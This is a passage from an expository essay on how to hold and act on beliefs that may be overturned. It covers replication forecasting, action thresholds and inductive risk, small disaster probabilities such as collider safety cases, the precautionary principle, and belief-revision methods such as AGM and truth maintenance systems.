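The effect of wording also makes Vickers's historical claim harder to check. According to Alai, Vickers holds that whenever scientists later rejected a widely accepted claim, at least about 6% of specialists had still been debating it. If rewording a statement can raise agreement from 78% to over 99%, historians cannot reliably tell 94% agreement from 95% in a community that nobody surveyed, such as the physicists of 1890. They can be more confident in cases such as continental drift, where the disagreement was large and left a record.

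The team later used the same method to survey astrobiologists about extraterrestrial life. It emailed 1,176 of them in February 2024, and 44.6% replied. Agreement fell from 89.7% after two days to 86.5% by the end of the survey. By then the network had grown to 80 institutions with about 50,000 scientists, so it could survey many more claims.

Percentages of this kind also help readers judge lists of dissenters. Hawks reports that Thorp's editorial cites the communication researcher Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who observes that opponents can easily discredit an appeal to consensus by finding a few scientists who disagree. The Discovery Institute, an American group opposed to the theory of evolution, has gathered more than 1,000 signatures from dissenters, using a definition of "scientist" broad enough to include surgeons and civil engineers. Vickers and colleagues estimate that at least 10 million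 people meet that definition, so 1,000 dissenters are compatible with 99.99% agreement. In a specialty of 2,000 people, however, 500 dissenters would be a quarter of the field.

### Claims that do not pass

Vickers thinks a claim that passes his test will last, but a claim that fails may also last. In his assessment, the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs has not passed yet, though it is getting closer.

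Most claims that people have to act on are like this. In 1958, the advice to lay babies on their fronts would not have passed the test, because textbooks disagreed about whether position mattered. This counts in favour of the test, but the opposite advice would not have passed either, so a parent could not have used the test to choose between them.

De Melo-Martín doubts that certainty has much practical value, since people can usually act when they are fairly sure. Vickers agrees that a government in a hurry may have to go with its best guess, but he thinks an account of established facts is still useful. One example he gives is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which marks many statements in its reports with a level of confidence but states others as plain facts. The panel has no agreed rule for when to leave the qualifier out.

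The test may be most useful for saving effort. A system with limited time for rechecking can leave the claims that clearly pass until last. For the rest, it needs an estimate of how likely each claim is to be overturned.

### Forecasting which findings will replicate

SCORE, the programme in which 49% of the social-science papers replicated, also tested whether people and machines could predict the outcomes. One team, repliCATS, had groups hold a structured discussion of each claim before estimating how likely it was to replicate. Another, Replication Markets, ran prediction markets, in which people trade on the outcomes they expect. The Center for Open Science reports success rates of 76% and 78%. Predicting failure every time would have been right about half the time, so these forecasters had real skill. But each figure uses the measure of success that suited that method best, so the figures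 may somewhat overstate the forecasters' accuracy.

Three other teams built automated methods, one of which used prediction markets with bots as traders. None of the three was consistently effective, although earlier studies had reported better results for machines. The programme began in 2019, so the failure of these methods is weak evidence about what newer language models can do.

Simpler checks may not be good substitutes for replication. SCORE also examined whether other researchers could reproduce a paper's result from the same data, and whether the result held under different reasonable analyses. These measures were only weakly related to each other and to whether the finding replicated. A result can follow correctly from its data and still fail to appear in new data, for example because the original sample was unusual.

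Medical researchers grade evidence for a similar purpose. Reviewers typically give a high grade when they think further research is unlikely to change an estimate much, and a low one when they think it probably will. The cardiology recommendations backed by several trials lasted much better than those based on opinion, which suggests that the strength of evidence helps predict which claims will last. But in 2016 Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues tested grades of this kind and found them poor at predicting which estimates would stay stable as new studies arrived. High-grade estimates changed more often than experts expected, and low-grade ones less often.

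A low grade therefore doesn't mean that a claim will be overturned. The advice to lay babies on their backs has stood for more than thirty years, even though the WHO graded the evidence for it "very low".

### Finding a few errors among mostly sound beliefs

About half of the claims that forecasters assessed in SCORE failed. A medical textbook or an encyclopedia should contain far fewer errors, so the same level of skill would be much less useful for finding them.

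Suppose a forecaster is right about 77% of true claims and 77% of false ones. She passes the claims she thinks are true and flags the rest. The table shows her results for 10,000 claims from a weak source, of which 49% are true, and 10,000 from a strong source, of which 95% are true.

| | Weak source (49% true) | Strong source (95% true) |
|---|---|---|
| True claims she passes | 3,773 | 7,315 |
| False claims she passes | 1,173 | 115 |
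| Share of passed claims that are true | 76% | 98.5% |
| True claims she flags | 1,127 | 2,185 |
| False claims she flags | 3,927 | 385 |
| Share of flagged claims that are false | 78% | 15% |

Her flags are usually right for the weak source but usually wrong for the strong one, although her skill is the same. This is because even a small error rate among 9,500 true claims produces more mistaken flags than there are false claims to find. A reader who rejected everything she flagged in the strong source would reject 2,185 true claims along with 385 false ones.

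Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of her value here. Someone who accepted every claim from the strong source would be right 95% of the time, compared with her 77%, but would find no errors.

Her flags are still useful for deciding what to recheck. If a publisher can recheck 2,570 claims, and the recheck is reliable, it will find 385 errors by checking the ones she flagged, compared with about 128 by checking claims at random. Until the recheck, the publisher should lower its credence in a flagged claim from 95% to 85%, which is still high enough to keep using the claim for many purposes.

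The forecaster would have to be right about 96% of the true claims, while still catching 77% of the false ones, for half of her flags to be correct. A second forecaster with her current skill could also help. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree in flagging about 296 false claims and 503 true ones, so 37% of the claims they both flagged would be false. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because forecasters who rely on the same clues, such as a study's size, tend to make the same mistakes.

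The example may also overstate the forecaster's accuracy. Her 77% comes from judging single findings, many of which no profession had accepted. The errors left in a good textbook have already convinced the experts who wrote and reviewed it, so a forecaster with similar training is likely to find them convincing too. For example, a panel of paediatricians in 1958 might well have accepted the claim that babies choke when laid on their backs.

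## When is a belief that may be wrong good enough to act on?

How sure someone needs to be before acting on a claim depends on what they would gain by acting if it is true and what they would lose if it is false. A publisher might keep printing a claim it is 85% sure of, but a surgeon would want to be surer than that before removing a kidney.

Let p be her credence in the claim. Suppose that acting gains G if the claim is true and loses L if it is false, both compared with not acting. On average, acting is then worth pG − (1 − p)L, which is more than zero when

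p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If the possible loss equals the possible gain, the threshold is 50%. It rises to about 91% if the loss is ten times the gain, and to about 99% if the loss is a hundred times the gain. If the gain is four times the loss, the threshold is only 20%, so it can be reasonable to act on a claim that is probably false, as people do when they leave a building because the fire alarm is ringing.

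Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, applied the rule to a man who wants to skate on a frozen lake and is 80% confident that the ice will hold. If he would enjoy an afternoon's skating as much as he would dislike a soaking, he should skate. If the water were deep enough to drown in, and he considered drowning a thousand times worse than missing the skating, he would need to be 99.9% sure, even though his evidence about the ice would be the same.

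Gains and losses here are measured in value, not money. For a man of moderate means with a credence of 80%, an even bet of $1 is good, but Jeffrey thinks an even bet of $1,000 is not.

The rule can often be applied without precise estimates. Only the ratio of L to G matters, and a skater with a threshold of 50% does not need to know whether his credence should be 60% or 85%. When the possible loss is large, though, overconfidence can turn an expected gain into a loss. Suppose a system acts only on claims it holds with 95% confidence, where each true claim gains 1 and each false one loses 10. If the system is well calibrated, it gains 0.45 per claim on average. If only 80% of those claims are true, it loses 1.2 per claim.

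A claim can be well enough supported to act on for one purpose but not for another. Jeffrey's example is the claim that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. Suppose tests justify a credence of 99%. If infecting a pet monkey is 20 times as bad as protecting it is good, a vet needs a credence of about 95% and can use the batch. If infecting a child is 1,000 times as bad as protecting the child is good, a doctor needs a credence of 99.9%, so the tests don't justify giving the batch to children.

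### Who should set the threshold?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot avoid setting thresholds for evidence themselves. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison should require more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously put the question that way.

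The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Whether a hypothesis is good enough to act on depends on the harm that such an error would do.

Jeffrey drew the opposite conclusion from the vaccine example. He argued that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses, but should report probabilities and let each user apply a threshold. If a scientist announces that the batch is clean, the verdict may suit the vet but not the doctor. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would not help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey admitted that science does not look like this. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for instance, list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

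Rudner had already considered this proposal and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% has also accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 99%. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. The objection seems less damaging in practice, since a doctor with a threshold of 99.9% will still make the right choice if the true figure is 98.5% rather than 99%.

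In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas gave a stronger answer to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, arguing that scientists take inductive risks long before they have a probability to report. Her evidence comes from research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats, and regulators relied heavily on its count of liver tumours in the females. Pathologists have examined the same slides at least three times, with different results. In the third reading, in 1990, seven pathologists used new standards that were supposed to make the growths easier to classify, but they still disagreed and settled the classifications by majority vote.

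A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than it may be, while classing them all as cancer will make it look more dangerous, and industry may pay for needless regulation. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because the two higher doses visibly damaged the liver and most of the borderline growths were in those groups. The 1990 reading led the state of Maine to relax its rules.

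Another choice was whether to assume that a low enough dose does no harm. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than untreated rats, but only 50 rats received that dose. If it gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, there would be about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of seeing no extra cases. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

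She thinks scientists should weigh the foreseeable harm of a mistake when they make such choices. She does not think values can count as evidence, and "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" remains a bad argument. Values also do not matter where error is very unlikely or would affect nobody outside the field.

Brown writes in *For Values in Science* that most specialists now agree that science should not aim to be free of social and ethical values, and that Douglas's argument is perhaps the strongest reason. Brown adds that a scientist who hedges every statement becomes less useful to people who need advice, so deciding how much to hedge also takes a value judgement. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers cannot, for practical reasons, avoid such judgements. Brian MacGillivray disagreed in 2019, defending the value-free ideal for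 risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright replied in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019) that research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

Jeffrey and Douglas are both partly right. One verdict cannot suit every user, so a system should report a credence where it can. But the credence depends on earlier choices, and users need to know about the ones that matter most. The pathologists could have published two tumour counts, with and without the borderline growths. This works for a few large choices, but Brown points out that scientists make too many choices to report them all.

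### Believing a claim and accepting it for a purpose

Jeffrey quotes the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that to decide is to choose an action, not to accept a hypothesis, even if the two are closely connected. Philosophers have since found a way to use the word "accept" while keeping this distinction. In 1992 L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that a claim is true, and acceptance as a policy of using the claim as a premise in reasoning. People can decide to accept a claim but not to believe it. Michael Bratman argued the same year that what a person reasonably accepts can vary with what she is doing, while what she reasonably believes at a given time does not.

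Suppose a woman believes that repairing her roof will cost about £10,000, but the estimates go up to £13,000. When she decides whether she can afford the work, she accepts that it will cost £13,000, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster. If a friend asks her to guess the final bill, she still says £10,000, because her belief has not changed. Acceptance can also be less cautious than belief, as when a lawyer who doubts her client's innocence prepares the defence on the premise that he is innocent.

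A truth-recognition system can likewise separate how confident it is in a claim from whether it accepts the claim for a given purpose. It can hold a claim at 85%, accept it for some purposes and refuse it for others, and keep the 85% on record for the next decision. People who pass on the acceptance without the purpose can mislead others. If a vet accepts that a vaccine is safe enough for animals and writes "free of live virus" on the box, a doctor who finds it may assume the claim is certain enough to give the vaccine to children.

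When an action depends on several claims, the threshold applies to the probability that all of them are true. If a plan works only when ten independent claims are all true, and each has a credence of 95%, the plan has about a 60% chance of working. That is far below a threshold of 91%, even though each claim passes it on its own.

### Keeping options open

The simple rule compares acting now with never acting, but people can often wait, or start and stop later, and these options change the answer.

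Suppose a government has a credence of 0.85 in the claim behind a policy that could run for ten years. Each year the policy gains 1 if the claim is true and loses 4 if it is false. Whatever the government does, it will learn after one year whether the claim is true. The threshold for acting is 0.8, so the claim passes.

If the government adopts the policy irrevocably, it expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 a year, or 2.5 over the ten years. If it can drop the policy, it expects 0.25 in the first year. It then keeps the policy only if the claim is true, so it expects 0.85 × 9 = 7.65 over the remaining nine years, for a total of 7.9. If it waits a year and then adopts the policy only if the claim is true, it expects 7.65.

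| Choice | First year | Next nine years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt, with the option to stop | 0.25 | 7.65 | 7.9 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0 | 7.65 | 7.65 |
| Adopt irrevocably | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |

Adopting the policy is therefore the best choice if the government can stop, but worse than waiting if it cannot. With a credence of p, irrevocable adoption is worth 10(5p − 4) and waiting is worth 9p, so adoption is better only if p is above 40/41, or about 97.6%. The threshold for a reversible policy is still 80%.

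These results depend on the assumptions. If stopping the policy costs more than about 1.7, the expected cost exceeds the 0.25 gained in the first year, and waiting becomes the better choice. But if the truth came out only after eight years, waiting would be worth 1.7, which is less than irrevocable adoption. In some cases the evidence also depends on what the government does, so it may learn nothing by waiting.

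In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that when developing wild land can't be undone, preserving it for now has an extra value if people may later learn how much it is worth. This holds even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. The OECD describes this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn.

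In the example, a government that ignored the chance to learn would expect nine years at 0.25 and so value a year's delay at 2.25. The true value is 7.65, so the chance to learn adds 5.4.

### Tiny probabilities of disaster

When a mistake could kill millions, people often rely on a calculation that puts the chance of disaster extremely low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

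P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The first term is the chance that the argument is sound and the disaster happens anyway. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens.

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the report had put the chance of disaster at 10%, the same correction would make hardly any difference.

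One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk estimate into three kinds. The calculation may contain a mistake, like the mismatch between metric and imperial units that led NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999. The model may leave out something important. Or the underlying theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculation 99.9%, the chance of at least one flaw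 is about 1.2%.

Physicists met this problem when critics worried that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. The safety case for the RHIC, an American collider, included an estimate that the risk from a hypothetical form of matter was below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. Even with one chance in 10,000 of an error at each step, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%. The RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The argument relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but nobody could have observed anything else, since observers exist only on planets that survive. After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the gap had not concealed a danger.

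Another worry was that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN might create a dangerous black hole. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists had not published any odds of such a disaster, but Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the collider, said at a conference that the chance was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that such an estimate is wrong must be far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

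The weak point in this reasoning is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. In their example, if that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total chance of disaster would be only two in a billion. Because a flaw in a safety argument is not evidence of danger, the reader is left with whatever probability she would have assigned without the argument, and for some alleged dangers that was already very low.

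Additional arguments can reduce the risk. In their analysis, Mangano and Steven Giddings argued first that black holes would evaporate at once, then that if they did not, they could not lose their electric charge, and finally that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. Arguments that share a theory are not fully independent, so the real improvement is smaller.

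Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action that can't be proved safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the method to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the estimate of one in a billion should still rise to about one in ten million.

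### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded the thermonuclear device Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to *66 years ago*, an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the device, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model. The physicists understood the theory, but they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7 in the fuel, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached several inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

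*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history, cites a telegram of 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave the test's scientific leaders an upper limit that allowed for about 15 megatons. The designers did not expect such a yield but said that safety planning should allow for it. The planners treated the most probable yield, 6 to 7 megatons, as good enough for protecting equipment, but used the maximum yield to protect people. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had positioned aircraft for an even larger explosion, and Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

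This caution did not protect the islanders, about 665 of whom received too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the predicted yield, because a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud of about the same height and width. The planners' rules required the zone of potentially harmful fallout to exclude inhabited islands, so their forecast of where the fallout would go must also have been wrong, and a generous margin on one number did not protect against that error.

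Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a US defence agency, so they had some reason to present the planners as careful. But their account does not make the safety case look better, because it adds a second failed prediction.

### The precautionary principle

Many governments have adopted the precautionary principle, a rule for acting on uncertain threats. In the mild version in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty about a threat of serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This fits the action threshold, since a cheap measure against a serious danger can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. A stronger version, from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts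 the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with it.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. A regulator who delays a new drug may protect some patients from side effects but let others die untreated. Taken literally, the principle forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. Banning a pesticide may protect wildlife but allow malaria to spread. Sunstein thinks the principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Doctors who told parents to lay babies on their fronts, for example, believed they were preventing choking. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the related argument that risk managers have to work with rough and disputed probabilities because doing nothing is one of the options.

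Defenders have replied by narrowing the principle. Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, argued in 2015 that a precaution must be consistent, meaning that the rule recommending it must not also forbid it because of its side effects. If delaying the drug threatens as much harm as approving it, the principle does not support delay. This answers the objection that the principle contradicts itself, but it may leave the regulator with no recommendation.

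Another reply connects the principle to minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax is far too cautious as a general rule. In the ten-year example, the worst outcome is a loss of 40 for irrevocable adoption, a loss of 4 for reversible adoption and no loss for waiting. Minimax therefore favours waiting over reversible adoption, even at a credence of 99.9%. Jeffrey thought extreme caution was sometimes right but that nobody had explained when.

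Stephen Gardiner offered an explanation in 2006, adapting conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. He argued that people should use such a rule only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and face an unacceptable outcome under the other options. He added that the threats must be realistic, which rules out the pencil. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes. The conditions exclude most ordinary regulation, and they exclude the new drug because patients have a great deal to gain from it. They don't specify how much evidence makes a threat realistic, so people have to rely on rough credences to decide that.

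If both choices carry a realistic threat, the value of keeping options open is a reason to prefer the choice that is easier to undo, which is not always the one that looks more cautious. The OECD points out that money spent on specialised equipment, such as a fishing fleet, can be as hard to recover as a lost natural resource. A government that builds a sea wall cannot get its money back if the flood never comes, though it may still be right to build it.

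## How can beliefs be held so that they can be withdrawn?

Being able to stop a policy helps little if nobody notices that the belief behind it has been overturned, or if people keep using other beliefs that depended on it. Logicians have worked out rules for giving up beliefs consistently, and computer scientists have built programs that track which beliefs depend on which.

### The rules of belief revision

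In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what became the standard theory of belief revision, called AGM after their initials. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything those sentences imply, and it describes three ways of changing the set. Expansion adds a belief and whatever follows from it. Contraction removes a belief without adding its negation. Revision adds a belief and removes enough of the others to keep the set consistent. To revise by a claim, one can first contract by its negation and then expand by the claim.

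Suppose a woman believes that her library opens every weekday and that today is a weekday. She concludes that it is open, but finds it shut when she gets there. She has to give up at least one of her two premises, and logic alone does not determine which. The AGM theory of belief revision assumes that she holds some beliefs more firmly than others and gives up the weaker one.

Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, explains the rules for revision in plain words. The first six are roughly these:

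1. The person believes everything that follows from her beliefs.
2. She believes the new claim.
3. She believes nothing that does not follow from her old beliefs and the new claim together.
4. If the new claim is compatible with her old beliefs, she keeps them all.
5. Her beliefs stay consistent, unless the new claim contradicts itself.
6. The wording of the new claim makes no difference.

The last two rules cover learning two things at once. If B is compatible with what she believes after learning A, then learning "A and B" should have the same result as learning A and then adding B.

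The rules are meant to ensure that a person gives up as little as possible. Rule 4 guarantees this when the new claim is consistent with her old beliefs. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, point out that the rules do not seem to guarantee it when the new claim contradicts those beliefs. A person who responded to every such contradiction by dropping all her old beliefs, keeping only the new claim and its consequences, would obey all eight rules.

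Taking the idea literally does not work either. While the woman believes that the library is open, she also believes "the library is open or there is life on Mars" and "the library is open or there is no life on Mars", since both follow. When she finds the library shut, she can't keep both, because together they imply that it is open. If she gives up as little as possible, she keeps one of them, and from that belief and the fact that the library is shut, she can deduce whether there is life on Mars. AGM avoids this by letting her compare several ways of giving up as little as possible and keep only what the best of them have in common.

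### A mistaken belief or a changed world

The library may have been open until a pipe burst this morning, in which case the woman's belief was right until then. Friedman and Halpern explain in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* that revision means deciding which old beliefs to discard, while update means working out what change in the world would explain the news. Update is a separate operation, which Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon described in 1991.

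The two operations can produce different beliefs from the same sentence. Suppose a man knows that exactly one of two lamps is on. If he learns that it is the left one, he should conclude that the right one is off. But if he learns that somebody has just made sure the left lamp is on, the right one may be on as well.

The World Health Organization's advice on treating COVID-19 has included both a revision and an update. In November 2020 it advised against the antiviral drug remdesivir for hospital patients. In September 2022, with more trial results, it revised that advice and recommended the drug for patients with severe but not critical illness. That same month it updated its advice on an antibody treatment it had recommended a year before. It now advised against the treatment because the virus had evolved and the antibodies no longer worked well against it, though the earlier advice had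 been sound for the earlier virus.

Friedman and Halpern show that much of the difference disappears if every claim carries a date, because a dated claim cannot stop being true.

### When new information should lose

Under Rule 2, the newest claim is always accepted. Friedman and Halpern, in *Belief Revision*, object that people often have good reason to reject a new claim. They imagine a scientist who believes that heavy things fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. One experiment will probably not change her mind, though several might.

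A defender of AGM can answer that the theory applies only once the person has accepted the new claim. That makes the rule harmless but leaves out the hard part, deciding what to accept. Friedman and Halpern distinguish two situations. If observations are completely reliable, the person should accept the new claim over any conflicting beliefs, and no later observation can contradict it. If observations can be wrong, the person should weigh the new claim against the old beliefs according to how strong each is.

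They also question the seemingly obvious consequence of the rules that learning something one already believes changes nothing. Suppose a detective believes that the butler and the cook are both innocent, and is slightly surer of the cook. If she learns that one of them is guilty, she will suspect the butler. But if a witness had first confirmed the butler's alibi, she would now suspect the cook. The alibi added no belief, but it changed which belief she later gave up. To represent this, a system must record how well supported each claim is, as well as which claims it accepts.

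### Which revision methods reach the truth

In 2011 Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets asked which methods of revising beliefs converge to the truth in the limit. They compared three methods in which a learner starts by ranking the possibilities by plausibility and always believes the most plausible one.

An ecologist wants to know whether an island has only foxes, only badgers or both. Her cameras can show that an animal is present but never that it is absent. If she believes the highest-ranked answer that fits her photographs, she has to rank "both" last. If she ranked it above "only foxes", then on an island with only foxes she would always believe there were badgers too, since no photograph could correct her. Suppose her order is "only foxes", "only badgers", "both", and the island has both.

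The first method, conditioning, eliminates every possibility that a photograph rules out. A photograph of a fox eliminates "only badgers" and one of a badger eliminates "only foxes", which leaves her with the truth.

The second method, lexicographic revision, keeps every possibility. It moves all those that fit the photograph above all those that do not, and otherwise leaves the order unchanged. After a photograph of a fox, the order is "only foxes", "both", "only badgers". After a second photograph, of a badger, it is "both", "only badgers", "only foxes", and "both" stays at the top from then on.

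The third method, minimal revision, changes the ranking as little as possible by moving only the most plausible possibility that fits the new photograph to the top. A photograph of a fox leaves "only foxes" at the top, a badger then replaces it with "only badgers", and the next fox brings back "only foxes". If the photographs keep alternating, the ecologist keeps changing her mind and never considers that the island might have both.

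Baltag and his colleagues assumed that all the observations are true and that every observable fact eventually turns up. They proved that the first two methods, given a suitable starting ranking, can then solve every problem of this kind that is solvable at all. For some problems, that ranking has to be unusual, with no most plausible member in certain sets of possibilities. Minimal revision, which changes its ranking the least of the three, cannot solve some of these problems, as in the island example.

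The other two methods handle mistaken observations differently. Suppose the island has only foxes, but somebody mislabels a photograph as a badger, and an expert later corrects the label and confirms that there are no badgers. An ecologist who uses conditioning has already crossed out "only foxes", so once she accepts the correction she has no possibilities left. Lexicographic revision moved "only foxes" down the ranking without removing it, so the ecologist can move it back to the top. This method still reaches the truth if there are finitely many mistakes and each is eventually corrected.

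### The certainty trap

Bayesian conditioning has the same weakness. Once a system's credence in a claim A is 1, learning E can't lower it, provided the system gave E a chance above 0. The new credence in A is the old chance that A and E are both true, divided by the old chance of E. If the credence in A is already 1, these two chances are equal, so the new credence is also 1.

A system can fall into this trap without claiming to be infallible, because ordinary conditioning gives a credence of 1 to whatever the system learns. Friedman and Halpern note that observations treated this way can't later be reversed. They mention a partial remedy, which is to be certain only of the instrument's reading. A nurse can then be certain that the thermometer reads 40 degrees and still doubt that the patient has a fever. The remedy is only partial because she may also have misread the thermometer.

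Jeffrey, who wanted scientists to report probabilities instead of verdicts, proposed a different rule in 1965. It applies when an experience makes a claim E more likely without making it certain. If q is the new credence in E, then

new credence in A = q × P(A | E) + (1 − q) × P(A | not E).

Suppose a doctor looks at a test strip in bad light and is 80% sure that it shows a positive line. She thinks the patient has a 90% chance of being infected if the line is there and a 10% chance if it isn't. She should then be 74% confident that the patient is infected (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74). When daylight shows that the strip is clearly negative, she can drop to about 10%. If she had treated the positive line as certain after the first look, she would have moved to 90% and had no consistent way to take account of what she saw in daylight.

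Jeffrey's rule keeps observations from becoming certainties, but it cannot lower the confidence of a system that is already certain of A, because both conditional probabilities are then 1. The system has to avoid certainty from the start. The statistician Dennis Lindley therefore advised people to reserve 0 and 1 for logical contradictions and logical truths. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

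Following the advice has little downside. A credence of 99.9999% supports almost any action that certainty would support, yet six independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if the claim is false than if it is true, would bring it down to about 50%. The advice can't cover every case. A spinner can stop at infinitely many exact points, and they can't all have a probability above zero. No one should be certain of every theorem, because people make mistakes when checking proofs.

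Jeffrey's rule also doesn't specify how to arrive at the 80%. If each uncertain observation sets a new credence, the final credences can depend on the order of the observations. Order stops mattering if the system instead records how much each observation multiplies the odds. Such a record also makes evidence easier to withdraw. If three independent trials each multiply the odds on a claim by 4, they raise it from even odds to 64 to 1, or 98.5%. If one trial turns out to be fraudulent, the system divides by 4 and holds the claim at 16 to 1, or 94%. A system that had stored only the 98.5% would have no record of the factor to divide by.

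### Storing beliefs with their reasons

In 1979, Jon Doyle, a computer scientist at MIT, described a program that did something similar for outright beliefs. He called it a truth maintenance system, though it keeps track of the reasons for beliefs and cannot check whether they are true. It stores each belief with the beliefs that justify it, and marks it "in" if at least one of its justifications still holds, and "out" otherwise. When a premise is marked "out", the program follows the stored links and re-marks every belief that depended on it.

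Suppose a hospital's system holds five beliefs about a drug, and a journal then retracts trial A.

| Belief | Stored reasons | After the retraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trial A is reliable | Premise | Out |
| 2. Trial B is reliable | Premise | In |
| 3. The drug prevents strokes | Belief 1 | Out |
| 4. Patients at high risk of a stroke should take the drug | Belief 3 | Out |
| 5. The drug can cause dizziness | Belief 1, or belief 2 alone | In |

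Belief 3 loses its only reason, so the system marks it and belief 4 "out". Belief 5 remains because trial B also found dizziness. Being "out" does not make a belief false, and the drug may still prevent strokes. If the journal reinstates the trial, the system can restore beliefs 3 and 4 at once because it has kept the reasons for them.

Doyle's program has to guard against circular support. If a guideline cites a review for a claim and a later edition of the review cites the guideline, each seems to justify the other even after the original trial has been withdrawn. The program therefore accepts a belief only if its support traces back to something outside the circle.

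Johan de Kleer's 1986 version stores each belief with every minimal set of assumptions that would support it. Beliefs 3 and 4 each have the single set {1}, while belief 5 has two sets, {1} and {2}. To show what would happen if a trial were withdrawn, the system ignores every set that contains it, so users can explore several possibilities without recalculating. The drawback is that the number of possible sets doubles with each added assumption and passes a million at 20.

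AGM would handle the retraction differently. Dropping belief 1 does not contradict belief 3, so a person who gives up as little as possible could go on believing that the drug prevents strokes, with no reason left to do so. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave a related example in 1991. A man reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source tells him that she had a child. Under one of AGM's rules for contraction, adding back a belief restores everything lost with it, so he must again believe in the son and the daughter, although his only source for them was the novel.

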